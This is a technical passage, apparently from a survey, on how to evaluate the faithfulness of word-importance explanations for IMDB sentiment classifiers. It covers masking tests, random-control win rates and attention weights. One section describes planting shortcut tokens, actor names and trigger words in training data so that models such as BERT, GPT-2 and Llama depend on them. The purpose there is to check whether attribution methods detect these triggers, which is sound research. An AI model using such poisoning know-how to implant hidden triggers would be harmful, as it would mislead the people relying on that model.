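The gradient is no better than chance for the LSTM, since its 95% confidence interval includes zero, yet it beats gradient × input for RoBERTa. Integrated gradients scores highest for both classifiers, though for the LSTM its lead over attention weights is within the margin of error. It does not keep this lead on other tasks. On one set of artificial question-answering problems, it scored −27.9% with RoBERTa, worse than masking at random. Madsen and colleagues conclude that nobody can recommend a method in general and that each combination of model and task needs its own test.

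Retraining takes computing time, but the bigger problem is that the tester no longer measures the classifier that labelled the review. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on typed ratings such as "7/10". A highlight on the rating is then perfectly faithful. But once the ratings are masked, a new classifier will learn from words like "boring" and "wonderful" and may do nearly as well, so the highlight gets little credit. Recursive ROAR then scores the words that the new classifier uses, which the original ignored. The result describes how well a method works for a kind of classifier trained on this dataset, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't show whether a particular classifier used a particular word.

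The masks can also leak the label. If a method masks "bad" wherever it supports a negative label, the word remains mostly in positive reviews, and the new classifier can learn to treat it as a sign of praise. Accuracy may then rise as the method masks more words. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can only make a method look less faithful than it is.

### Training the classifier to expect gaps

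Retraining is unnecessary if the classifier is trained from the start to handle missing words. For each text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extend the idea to any amount of masking. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in each text of the other half. The resulting RoBERTa classifier has an F1 of 95% on IMDB, the same as the ordinarily trained one in the Recursive ROAR experiments. They then test statistically whether the network's internal vectors for masked reviews resemble those for held-out reviews with random masks. This test can detect unusual inputs but can't prove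 that there are none. In the examples they show in detail, masked reviews passed consistently only with the new training.

The faithfulness test follows Recursive ROAR without the retraining. The tester masks the 10% of tokens ranked most important, scores the remaining tokens again, masks another 10%, and compares the fall in F1 with the fall under random masking. The table gives the results for RoBERTa on IMDB. Signed importance scores rank a token by how strongly it supports the label, and absolute scores rank it by the size of its effect in either direction.

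| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, signed | 130.7% |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 77.3% |
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 47.8% |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 39.8% |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 35.4% |
| Gradient × input, absolute | 24.7% |
| Gradient × input, signed | −6.2% |

A score above 100% is possible because signed methods remove only the words that support the label. The remaining words that oppose it can switch the classifier to the opposite label, which lowers F1 below its level for a fully masked review. Absolute scores don't separate supporting words from opposing ones, so it is unfair to compare 130.7% with 47.8%. It is also hard to compare papers that don't state whether their scores are signed or absolute. The margins of error are wide among the four methods that ignore the sign, and the order of the top three is uncertain.

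Leave-one-out does surprisingly well for a method that gives both words in the toy model a score of 0. It is helped by two features of the test. First, the test masks words, as leave-one-out does, and this classifier has learned to handle masks. Second, the test recomputes the scores after every step. Once "excellent" is masked, leave-one-out gives "superb" the full score of 1, so it finds repeated praise in stages. A coloured review shows only the first stage, so most of the 130.7% comes from rankings that its reader would not see. The same is true of the scores from Recursive ROAR.

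The classifier must be trained for this test, so someone who already has one in use cannot test its highlights this way without training another. Madsen and colleagues developed the procedure for models like BERT and RoBERTa, which have a [MASK] token, rather than for prompted language models. They did not test whether the new training itself makes explanations more faithful. They argue that no valid comparison with an ordinary classifier is possible, because the test isn't valid for ordinary classifiers.

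F-Fidelity (Xu Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also fine-tunes the model so that it adapts to altered inputs. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) object that this tests whether an explanation would be faithful if the model understood altered texts, while an auditor wants to know about the model people are using. They add that the fine-tuning takes hours for each dataset and model. Their first objection has less force against Madsen and colleagues, who intend people to use the specially trained classifier.

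### Classifiers with different limits

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Normalized AOPC* that comparing comprehensiveness scores is not a valid way to tell whether one classifier is easier to explain than another, even when the explanations are perfect. They found eleven studies at leading conferences that made such comparisons.

Their proof uses two linear classifiers and a text with four features, which we can treat as words. The words contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the output of classifier A, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to that of classifier B. Both outputs add up to 1, and the correct importance scores are the contributions themselves. Removing the words one by one, starting with the most important, lowers A's output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For B, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Sufficiency is the average drop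 when the least important words are removed first, and lower is better. It is 0.50 for A and 0.35 for B. Classifier B does better on both tests only because it relies on fewer words.

How a classifier combines words affects comprehensiveness even more. Edin and colleagues compare a classifier that needs only one word of a pair with one that needs both. For the same four-word input, the best possible ranking for the first classifier has a comprehensiveness of 0.60, while the worst possible ranking for the second has 0.65. If IMDB reviews repeat their verdict, as the evidence on rewritten reviews suggests, explanations of a classifier that needs only one expression of praise will have low comprehensiveness, however good they are.

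Edin and colleagues propose to measure each score against the lowest and highest values that any ranking could reach for that classifier and that text:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

After normalising, the correct ranking in the linear example has a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0 for both classifiers. Normalising also makes a single score easier to interpret. On one dataset, the highest possible comprehensiveness before normalising averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first and far below it for the second.

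Edin and colleagues use a search to find the limits because there are too many possible rankings to try them all. Twelve words can be ranked in 479 million ways, and the median IMDB review in their sample of 1,000 has 132 words. Their program builds rankings one word at a time and keeps only the best five at each step, which takes up to about 87,000 runs of the classifier for a 132-word review. Across five datasets, including IMDB, they found that normalising can change which model appears to have the most faithful explanations.

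Normalising still doesn't solve the problem of strange inputs. Edin and colleagues replace words with [MASK], and a search for the largest possible drop may well find combinations of masks for which the classifier gives odd outputs. The correction also matters less for choosing an explanation method than for choosing a classifier. For one review and one classifier, it rescales the scores of all methods in the same way and does not change their order, though the order of their averages over many reviews can change. Huang and Chan correct for a different imbalance by fixing the expected share of words kept when they blank words at random.

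### Fifty random controls

Basu and Chakraborty leave the model as it is and compare each highlight with random controls. Their test, ICE (Intervention-Consistent Explanation), keeps the top 20% of tokens and either deletes the rest or replaces them with filler. It then measures how much of the model's support for the label survives:

retention = (s(highlighted words) − s(empty)) / (s(full text) − s(empty))

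Here, s is the model's score for its label, and "empty" means the prompt without a review. The program repeats the measurement with 50 random sets of tokens, each the same size as the set of highlighted words. The win rate is the share of these random sets that the highlighted words beat.

In one example, the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scores 0.78 and an empty text scores 0.50. The two words with the highest attention weights, "gorgeous" and "seductive", score 0.72 on their own. Their retention is therefore (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. If this beats 46 of the 50 controls, the win rate is 92%. The one-sided p-value is the number of controls that do at least as well, plus 1, divided by 51, which would be 5/51, or about 0.10. With 50 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02.

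The filler consists of tokens from other texts in the same dataset, filtered to remove those that suggest a label. It keeps the text at its original length, but the text is still incoherent. In the example, using filler lowers the score to 0.61, the retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%. Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60%, and anti-faithful, meaning worse than random words, if it is below 50%.

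They tested seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on 500 texts from each dataset, cut to 512 tokens. The win rates on IMDB, in percent, were:

| Model | Attention, deletion | Attention, filler | Gradient, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44.0 | 38.3 | 42.6 |
| LFM2 | 50.3 | 49.4 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 52.5 | 75.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 71.3 | 91.8 | 68.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.8 | 89.8 | 78.4 |
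| DeepSeek 7B | 84.6 | 80.5 | about 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.9 | 96.3 | 91.4 |

The win rate depends far more on the model than on whether the scores come from attention weights or gradients. Under deletion, attention has the higher win rate for six of the seven models (all except LFM2), but its lead exceeds six points only for DeepSeek. For GPT-2, both methods do worse than choosing words at random. The attention scores are averaged over all the parallel attention operations in every layer, so using the weights more selectively might give better or worse results.

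Whether the other words are deleted or replaced with filler can reverse the conclusion. Attention in Llama-3.1 has a win rate of 52.5% with deletion, which is close to chance, but 75.3% with filler. For Llama-3.2, the win rate rises from 71.3% to 91.8%. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting four fifths of a long review damages the input so much that good and bad highlights become harder to tell apart. On short texts, deletion more often gives the higher win rate. Their most extreme case comes from e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another, where attention in Llama-3.2 drops from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with filler. Switching between the two methods moves 5 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset across 55%, the minimum they treat as positive evidence.

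They recommend reporting both figures and treating any gap as uncertainty about the explanation. This is sensible, but agreement between the figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because both tests produce texts unlike any review. The filler may also contain sentiment words that got past the filter, and the audit of leftover words covered three other datasets, not IMDB.

Random controls reveal failures that raw scores don't show. Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, method and English dataset had win rates below 50%, and most of these involved gradients. In some short film-review sentences, the gradient of Llama-3.1 ranked "a" as the most important word, ahead of the adjectives. Basu and Chakraborty also compared their verdicts with ERASER's comprehensiveness on 120 tests of written reasoning steps, and the two disagreed in 53. In 49 of those, only comprehensiveness was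 favourable, because removing almost anything from the reasoning lowered the score. The exact count depends on their cutoff for a favourable verdict.

The IMDB figures for GPT-2 deserve little weight. In a separate experiment with different prompts, the model labelled only 42% of reviews correctly with the standard wording, which is worse than guessing. Attention's win rate also depended on the prompt, not just the model. It was 60.2% with the standard wording, compared with 44.0% in the main results, and ranged from 34.8% to 75.4% across three prompts.

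For BERT, by contrast, the gradient did significantly better than random controls on 57.4% of the IMDB reviews and attention weights did so on 33.2%, while LIME and integrated gradients did so on none. Yet integrated gradients had the best score for RoBERTa under Recursive ROAR. These results come from different models and different tests. ICE keeps one set of words, while Recursive ROAR masks words in stages and retrains the model. Someone looking for a published test that favours a particular method therefore has a good chance of finding one.

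### Win rates and human rationales

Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between the win rate and how closely highlighted words matched the words people chose, which suggests that checking for a match can't replace deleting words. They used e-SNLI, where people have marked the words that justify each label. For each text, they divided the number of words that both the method and the people had chosen by the number that either had chosen. All six correlations between this overlap and the win rate, for attention weights and gradients in GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, were between −0.02 and 0.04.

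With about 400 texts per model, the study could have missed a correlation below roughly 0.14. Each text's win rate was also calculated from only 50 controls, which adds noise that pulls correlations towards zero. Even so, the result does not support judging an explanation's faithfulness by how sensible its words look. Nobody has yet repeated the study on IMDB, where reviews are much longer and contain many more words that a person might reasonably mark.

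### What a high win rate leaves open

A win rate counts how often the highlighted words retain more of the model's support than the controls do, but not how much more. If the highlighted words retain 31% and every control retains 30%, the win rate is 100%. Basu and Chakraborty therefore also report how far the retention lies above the control average, in standard deviations of the controls. For attention in Qwen on IMDB, this distance is 1.96, which is large but still does not show how much of the model's support the words retain.

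A high win rate also does not mean that every highlighted word mattered. Suppose a single token decides the label of a 250-token review, and the highlight contains this token and 49 irrelevant ones. A random set of 50 tokens has a 20% chance of containing the decisive token and tying with the highlight. Otherwise it loses, so the expected win rate is 80%. This is comfortably "faithful" by the scale above, even though 49 of the 50 highlighted tokens are irrelevant. A perfect explanation of this review could not score higher. The limits of win rates, like those of comprehensiveness, therefore depend on the model and the text, and a model with a win rate of 95% does not necessarily have better explanations than one with 80%.

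ICE also tests only whether the highlighted words are enough for the model's prediction. In a review that says the same thing ten times, many different sets of 50 words may be enough, and the test can't show which of them the model used when it had the whole review. Highlighting 20% of the words is also a choice, and Basu and Chakraborty varied that share only on French and German texts, where one win rate rose from 47.2% to 66.6% as the share went from 10% to 50%.

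The most serious limitation is that random words are an easy control to beat, because most tokens in a review are neutral. Even the program imagined earlier, which colours words using the dataset's list of ratings and ignores the classifier, would probably beat most random controls whenever the classifier is accurate. A faithful highlight should usually beat random words, but a merely plausible one can too. To tell them apart, a tester needs a case where the words that decide the label are not the ones a reader would expect, and must know which words those are, for instance by having planted them.

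## Do the methods find words known to decide the label?

A tester plants words in some training reviews, sets the labels of those reviews to match, trains a classifier and confirms that it uses the planted words to decide the label. A good attribution method should then rank those words first. The test removes no words from reviews, so it avoids the garbled inputs that weaken deletion tests.

### Three planted shortcuts

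A team at Google Research set out this procedure in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They had a developer in mind who suspects that a classifier has learned a shortcut and needs a method that would reveal it. They invented tokens that occur in no review, such as #0 and #1, and planted them according to three rules:

- **Single token:** #0 gives the review one label and #1 gives it the other.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 have this effect only if the review also contains another special token.
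- **Ordered pair:** the review contains both #0 and #1, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The two-token rules imitate typed ratings such as "3 out of 10", where the label depends on a combination of tokens and their order.

To make a planted review, the team drew a review from the dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label by the rule, regardless of the review's original sentiment. These additions enlarged the training set by 20%, so about one training review in six contained a shortcut. For the rules with two tokens, the team also inserted just one of the tokens into some ordinary reviews without changing their labels, so a single token doesn't predict the label or reveal that a review is artificial.

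Because the data includes ordinary reviews, the classifier has to use the text and learn both #0 and #1 to label accurately. If it learned only what #0 means, it would have to label the reviews with #1 by their text, and it would get about half of them wrong because the planted labels are unrelated to the text.

Two checks confirm that the classifiers rely on the planted tokens. On test reviews that all contain the shortcut, BERT and the LSTM were right at least 99.7% of the time, for all three rules and on all three datasets. Classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in those texts predicts the label. The shortcuts lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary IMDB reviews by an average of 0.2 percentage points and did not lower the LSTM's.

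These checks don't prove that the rest of the review has no influence. In about half of the planted reviews, the text supports the planted label, so "wonderful" could still raise the logit a little and deserve some credit. The team therefore repeated the experiment with planted labels that always contradicted the original ones, and the results were very similar.

### Which methods found the planted tokens

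The main measure is precision at k, the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that are planted. Here k is the number of tokens in the shortcut, which is 1 for the single token and 2 for the other rules. If the top two tokens in a review with an ordered pair are #0 and "terrible", the precision for that review is 0.5, because only #0 was planted. The table gives averages for IMDB, where a random ranking scores at most 0.01.

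| Classifier and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LSTM, gradient (L2 norm) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
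| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

LIME used 3,000 samples and replaced removed words with the unknown-word token. Integrated gradients explained the logit, with [MASK] as the reference input for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM.

The single-token shortcut is too easy a test, because seven of the eight combinations find it almost every time. One of the seven, gradient × input on the LSTM, drops to 0.35 when the shortcut needs a second token. The L2 norm is clearly the best choice for BERT. It also scored at least 0.99 with all three rules on the other two datasets, SST-2 and a collection of toxic Wikipedia comments. On the LSTM, however, it misses about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts. Each result comes from a single trained copy of the classifier, so small differences in the table may not recur if the classifier is trained again.

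The settings of a method can matter as much as the method. Averaging BERT's gradient instead of taking its norm lowers precision for the single token from 0.99 to 0.41. For the same token, integrated gradients score 0.99 with [MASK] as the reference input, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with the padding token. Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowers the [MASK] score to 0.80. With only 100 samples, LIME's precision for BERT's ordered pairs is 0.44 instead of 0.71. A report that integrated gradients or LIME failed on a classifier therefore means little without the settings.

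### Why the ranking changes with the model

The team suggests that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. Each layer of BERT adds its result to the vector it received, so a gradient can travel back to the embeddings without passing through every transformation. The LSTM in the test has no such connections. The team did not test this guess, and it doesn't explain why the L2 norm still finds the LSTM's single token every time. That result shows the LSTM's gradients aren't too noisy to reveal one decisive token.

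When two tokens are planted, the LSTM's L2 norm apparently finds one and misses the other. The team also measured how far down the ranking one has to read to find every planted token. For the LSTM's L2 norm, the average is 22 for the token in context and 50 for the ordered pair. For BERT's, it is 2 for both rules, the best possible result.

Part of the difference between methods may come from the sign of the scores. For the LSTM's token in context, gradient × input has an average depth of 212, while a random ranking has 161. A method that failed to pick out one of the tokens would have about the same depth as a random ranking, so gradient × input must often put a planted token near the bottom, where the test ranks tokens that count against the label. The test counts this as a failure, but a reader might still notice the token in a display that uses one colour for supporting words and another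 for opposing ones. L2 norm scores have no sign, so they can't put a token near the bottom for this reason.

### Real names instead of invented tokens

Planted tokens are easier to find than ordinary evidence because each one determines the label by itself, and no other word in the review can replace it. A word like "wonderful" is usually one of many words that indicate the label. There is little reason to trust a method on subtler evidence if it misses planted tokens, and even a method that finds them may rank ordinary praise badly.

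Invented tokens also differ from real words in how BERT learns their embeddings. BERT learned the embedding of "wonderful" from large amounts of text before it was trained on any labelled review, but it learns the embedding of #0 only from the planted reviews. This could affect the size of the gradient, so the L2 norm's success might not carry over to real words.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used real names and a much weaker shortcut in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They shortened IMDB reviews to two sentences, around an actor's name where they could find one, and changed the names in a few training reviews. In one version, "Morgan Freeman" became a sign of a positive review and "Adam Sandler" a sign of a negative one. They then trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to label the reviews.

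The names had a large effect even when only 0.3% of the training reviews contained shortcuts. GPT-2 labelled 84.1% of positive reviews correctly with the original name, but only 54.3% with the name it had learned to associate with negative reviews. For negative reviews, switching to the name it associated with positive reviews lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 33.4%. The names therefore influence the label without always deciding it, which might also be true of real shortcuts.

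Eshuijs and colleagues inserted first a planted name and then a random name into the same positive review, and compared the two names' scores. They ignored the sign of the scores, so a name would not fail the test just because it counted against the label. LIME separated planted names from random ones better than integrated gradients did. LIME also did better than integrated gradients on BERT's two-token shortcuts, so the two studies had the same result despite using different models and shortcuts.

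The team's own method, Head-based Token Attribution, adds up what individual attention operations contribute to the label. Using a single run of the model, it matched LIME on one measure of separation and beat it on another. The team designed it after finding that a few of these operations process the planted names, so a test with planted names suits it particularly well.

A test can also use ordinary words by making them the only difference between the classes. *GECOBench* (2024) does this with male, female and non-binary versions of each sentence, so the gendered words are known to decide the label. It also examines whether the gender bias that BERT acquires in pretraining affects the importance scores. Real words, including actors' names, have the disadvantage that the model may associate them with something before the tester plants them.

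### Trigger words in a larger model

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, but without using reviews. They trained it to reply with one fixed token whenever a prompt contained a trigger word, then measured what share of the total importance each method gave to the trigger. Leave-one-out gave it 100%, Shapley value sampling 67%, LIME 37%, KernelSHAP 14% and integrated gradients 4%.

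Leave-one-out scores perfectly here because the trigger, unlike repeated praise in a review, has no substitute. Only deleting the trigger stops the fixed reply. Lee and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients did badly because it relies on points between embeddings. They used white space as the reference input, and the results for BERT show how much that choice can matter.

The figures were very different for another version of the model, which responded to the trigger less reliably. The methods ranked in the same order, but none gave the trigger more than 8% of the importance. These low scores may be errors, or they may be correct if the trigger had less influence on that model. A tester therefore has to confirm that the model uses the planted word before judging any method by it.

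Neither the GPT-2 nor the Llama study included the L2 norm of the gradient, the best method for BERT, so they don't show whether it also works for these models. *DMDIntel* (2026) compares methods on two larger models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, by checking whether they pick out sentiment words such as "unable" and "shrieking". Picking out such words makes a highlight plausible, but it doesn't show that the model used them.

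### Ratings that reviewers typed themselves

The ratings in IMDB reviews are a naturally occurring shortcut. As described earlier, Pezeshkpour and colleagues changed up to 38% of a BERT classifier's labels by inverting the ratings. They also checked whether attribution methods gave the ratings high scores. With integrated gradients, a number from 1 to 10 was among the five highest-scoring tokens in 78% of the 100 test reviews. The figure was 64% with the gradient and 1.7% for a random choice.

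The gradient might have done better with other settings. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* reports that Pezeshkpour and colleagues scored each token by the mean of its gradient, and that this method found the single planted token only 41% of the time with BERT.

These percentages also don't measure success the way precision does for planted tokens. Most labels stayed the same even after the most extreme change of rating, so the rating may have mattered little in many of the reviews, and a method may have been right to leave it out of the top five in those cases. The test shows that both methods can bring a real shortcut to a developer's attention, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong.

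The team also combined highlights with a search for the training reviews that most influenced a prediction, highlighting words in those reviews instead of the test review. Depending on the combination, ratings reached the top five in 48% to 99% of cases. Looking at training data can help because the same shortcut should appear repeatedly across the influential reviews, while highlighting a single test review shows it only once.

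Even when a method ranks a shortcut highly, a person still has to recognise it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested whether nine graduate students who had experience with similar models could do this. The researchers planted neutral adjectives, common first names or pronouns in IMDB training reviews so that these words predicted the label, then added the same words to test reviews where they did not predict it. The students looked at ten misclassified reviews per task and could run the classifier on their own texts.

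The students identified the planted words with an average accuracy of 31.6% when they saw highlights from integrated gradients, 3.7% when they saw influential training reviews without highlights, and 47.0% when they saw those training reviews with highlights. Nine people are too few to make the exact figures reliable. Still, even with the best of the three aids, the students were wrong about half the time, although they knew that each classifier had learned a shortcut.

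### Inserted and deleted sentiment

All these tests involve planting words and then looking for them. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, also tried the reverse, changing the sentiment of short sentences. They applied SHAP to features inside GPT-2 instead of to words. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that had learned to rewrite GPT-2's internal vectors as combinations of 32,768 features, only some of which are active at a time. The main experiments used sentences from SST-2, not IMDB reviews.

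The test used 100 pairs of sentences. In some, the team added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, and in others, they deleted the only sentiment word. They then measured the probability that SHAP gives a changed feature a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one, which would be 0.5 by guessing. It was 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions.

GPT-2 did respond to the deletions. Its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved in the expected direction in 77% of those pairs, compared with 70% for insertions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. There may be a simpler reason if the scores come from the edited sentence, as they do in a related part of the experiment. A feature that responded to the deleted word is usually inactive once the word is gone, and inactive features tend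 to get small scores.

The study also compared the scores with the effect of changing each feature inside GPT-2. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but none had a correlation above 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. Part of this gap may exist because the scores explained a small classifier the team had trained on the features, while the effects were changes in GPT-2's own output.

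### A classifier that can only use articles

Highlighting has a similar problem with missing words, because it can only mark words that are in the review. For example, if "the" occurred only in positive reviews, a classifier could label a review negative because it lacked "the", and highlighting could not show this.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoided this problem by planting evidence for both labels. They randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The opinions in the text no longer predicted the label, so a classifier that ignored the articles could only guess. The IMDB experiments gave a weaker guarantee that the classifier used the planted words, because it still needed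 the rest of the text to label the ordinary reviews.

The team trained an LSTM with attention, which labels a review from a weighted average of its word vectors, and it reached over 97% accuracy. The attention weights sum to 1, so nearly all the weight should have been on the articles if the weights showed what the classifier used. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Over eleven training runs, they received 10.3% of the attention on average.

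In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The articles in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. When the informative articles were in the first half, they received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. In one run they received almost all of it, and someone who had trained only that model would have concluded that attention works very well. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention and the random ones about 12.6%.

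Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before relying on it, by training a model that has to use known words and checking that the method highlights them. Attention weights failed this test on a classifier that could use only articles to predict the label, probably because an LSTM's vector for each word also carries information about the words around it. The classifier can use the vector at "hops" to detect whether the review says "a" or "the", so it does not need to put its attention on the articles.

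## Do attention weights explain the labels of recurrent models?

A model with attention computes its attention weights while it labels a review, so they require no extra computation. They are never negative and sum to 1, so they look like shares of responsibility for the label. They did badly on the planted articles, but that task was artificial. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether the weights explain the labels of recurrent models trained on ordinary text, and both sides have used IMDB reviews as evidence.

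### What the weights average

Most of these experiments use a bidirectional LSTM with one attention layer. One LSTM reads the review from left to right and another reads it from right to left. The hidden state of token t, written hₜ, joins the running states of the two LSTMs at that token. The attention layer then computes

sₜ = v · tanh(W hₜ + b)

αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

c = Σₜ αₜ hₜ

p = σ(θ · c)

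The first line gives each state a raw score, and the second turns the scores into attention weights αₜ. For example, three tokens with raw scores of 0, 0 and 2 get weights of about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. The vector c is the weighted average of the states, θ · c is the logit, and σ converts the logit into the probability of "positive". Training sets the values of v, W, b and θ.

Each attention weight applies to the hidden state at a word, and that state can also contain information about other words. In "what a waste of time", the state at "time" can record that the reviewer is complaining, because the left-to-right LSTM has already processed "waste". Adding the right-to-left LSTM allows any state to carry information from the whole review. Highlighting "time" by its attention weight therefore attributes everything in its state to that one word.

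Because the last layer is linear, the logit is itself a weighted average:

θ · c = Σₜ αₜ zₜ, where zₜ = θ · hₜ

Here zₜ is the logit that the classifier would return if token t had all the attention. Suppose a negative review has three states with zₜ equal to −4.4, −4.6 and −4.8. The classifier's logit is a weighted average of these values, so whatever the weights are, it lies between −4.8 and −4.4, and the probability of "positive" lies between 0.008 and 0.012. Putting nearly all the weight on the first word therefore gives almost the same output as putting it on the third. The attention weight shows how much a state counts in the average, but not the value of zₜ for that state.

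### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

According to Jain and Wallace, if attention weights explain a label, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different output.

To test the first property, they ranked each text's tokens by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. The table shows the averages for IMDB. The model without recurrence passes each embedding separately through a small layer and then averages the results using attention weights, so its states contain no information about neighbouring words.

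| Rankings compared | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and gradient, LSTM | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Attention and gradient, no recurrence | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Two rankings with a τ of 0.44 order 72% of token pairs the same way. The share is 67% at 0.34 and about 84% at 0.67. An earlier draft had lower τ values of about 0.37, 0.30 and 0.65, with the same pattern. Nearly every correlation on IMDB was statistically significant, but the reviews are long enough for even a weak relationship to be significant.

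The "gradient" in this comparison is the absolute value of gradient × input, because Jain and Wallace differentiated with respect to the entry that marks which vocabulary word occupies a position. They also held the attention weights fixed, so the score leaves out any effect a word has by changing them. They defend this choice by arguing that a highlight shows the weights as they are, and that the natural question is how much each word matters given those weights.

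Holding the attention weights fixed when computing gradients guarantees some agreement between the two in the model without recurrence. A token in that model can affect the output only through its own state, so its attention weight is a factor in its gradient. In the LSTM, a token affects many states, so its gradient combines all their weights. Some of the drop from 0.67 to 0.44 is therefore to be expected if the LSTM's states carry information about other words.

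Whether a correlation of 0.44 is low is hard to say. Jain and Wallace concede that how strong the correlation should be is subjective, and that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are a ground truth for judging attention. They also concede that the many irrelevant tokens in a text add noise to τ. But they argue that this noise should weaken the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out just as much. Averaged over their datasets, those two agree with each other better than either agrees with attention, by 0.2 or slightly more.

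For IMDB, the choice of measure matters greatly. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) used Pearson's correlation, which depends mainly on the few tokens with large scores. For an ordinary LSTM on IMDB, it reports correlations of 0.80 between attention and gradients and 0.68 between attention and integrated gradients. Attention and gradients seem to agree fairly well about which words in a film review score highest, and much less well about the order of the rest. Someone reading highlighted words cares mostly about the highest scores, so the τ of 0.44 makes attention look worse than it is for that purpose. Neely and colleagues' objection to judging methods by their agreement applies to both measures.

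### Different weights, same output

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace changed the weights but not the states. They first shuffled the weights of each text among its tokens 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. If one word has most of the weight and is responsible for the label, moving its weight to a random word should change the output considerably. In many texts, shuffling made little difference, even when one weight was very large. The main exception was a set of hospital notes that the model labeled for diabetes. Shuffling changed the output for patients with the disease, probably because a few words in their notes reveal the diagnosis.

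They then searched for the most misleading weights they could find. For each text, a program looked for weights as different as possible from the original ones that moved the output probability by no more than 0.01. It measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(α, α′) = ½ Σₜ αₜ ln(αₜ / mₜ) + ½ Σₜ α′ₜ ln(α′ₜ / mₜ)

where mₜ is the average of αₜ and α′ₜ. The divergence is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when no token has weight in both sets. If two tokens with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 swap them, the divergence is 0.37.

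Their best-known example is a negative IMDB review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The classifier gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and its attention weights highlight "waste". The search found weights that highlight "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. Shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Someone who saw only the second highlight might conclude that the model classified the review as negative because of the word "was". In many other texts, the search also found weights whose divergence from the original ones was close to the maximum.

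The formula for the logit implies that if nearly all the weight can move to "was" without changing the output, the state at "was" must by itself give a strongly negative logit. The word "was" isn't negative, so the negative sentiment in that state must come from other words. The example therefore doesn't show that "waste" was unimportant. "Waste" may already have affected many states before the attention layer averages them, and the weights can't show which word affected a state.

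None of this tests whether attention would expose the rating shortcut. According to the paper's appendix, Jain and Wallace replaced every word containing a digit with the symbol "qqq", so a classifier trained on that text can detect that a review contains a number but can't distinguish "10/10" from "1/10". The "waste of time" review is printed with "15" and "5" intact, so either the figure shows the text before the replacement or the rule did not apply to every review.

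### A narrower claim

The title *Attention is not Explanation* is broader than the claim Jain and Wallace ended up defending. Version 3 of the paper, dated 8 May 2019, followed an online discussion of a critical blog post. In that version's introduction, they ask whether attention gives a "faithful" explanation and limit the negative finding to a bidirectional LSTM with a standard attention mechanism. The abstract still concludes more generally that standard attention modules do not provide meaningful explanations.

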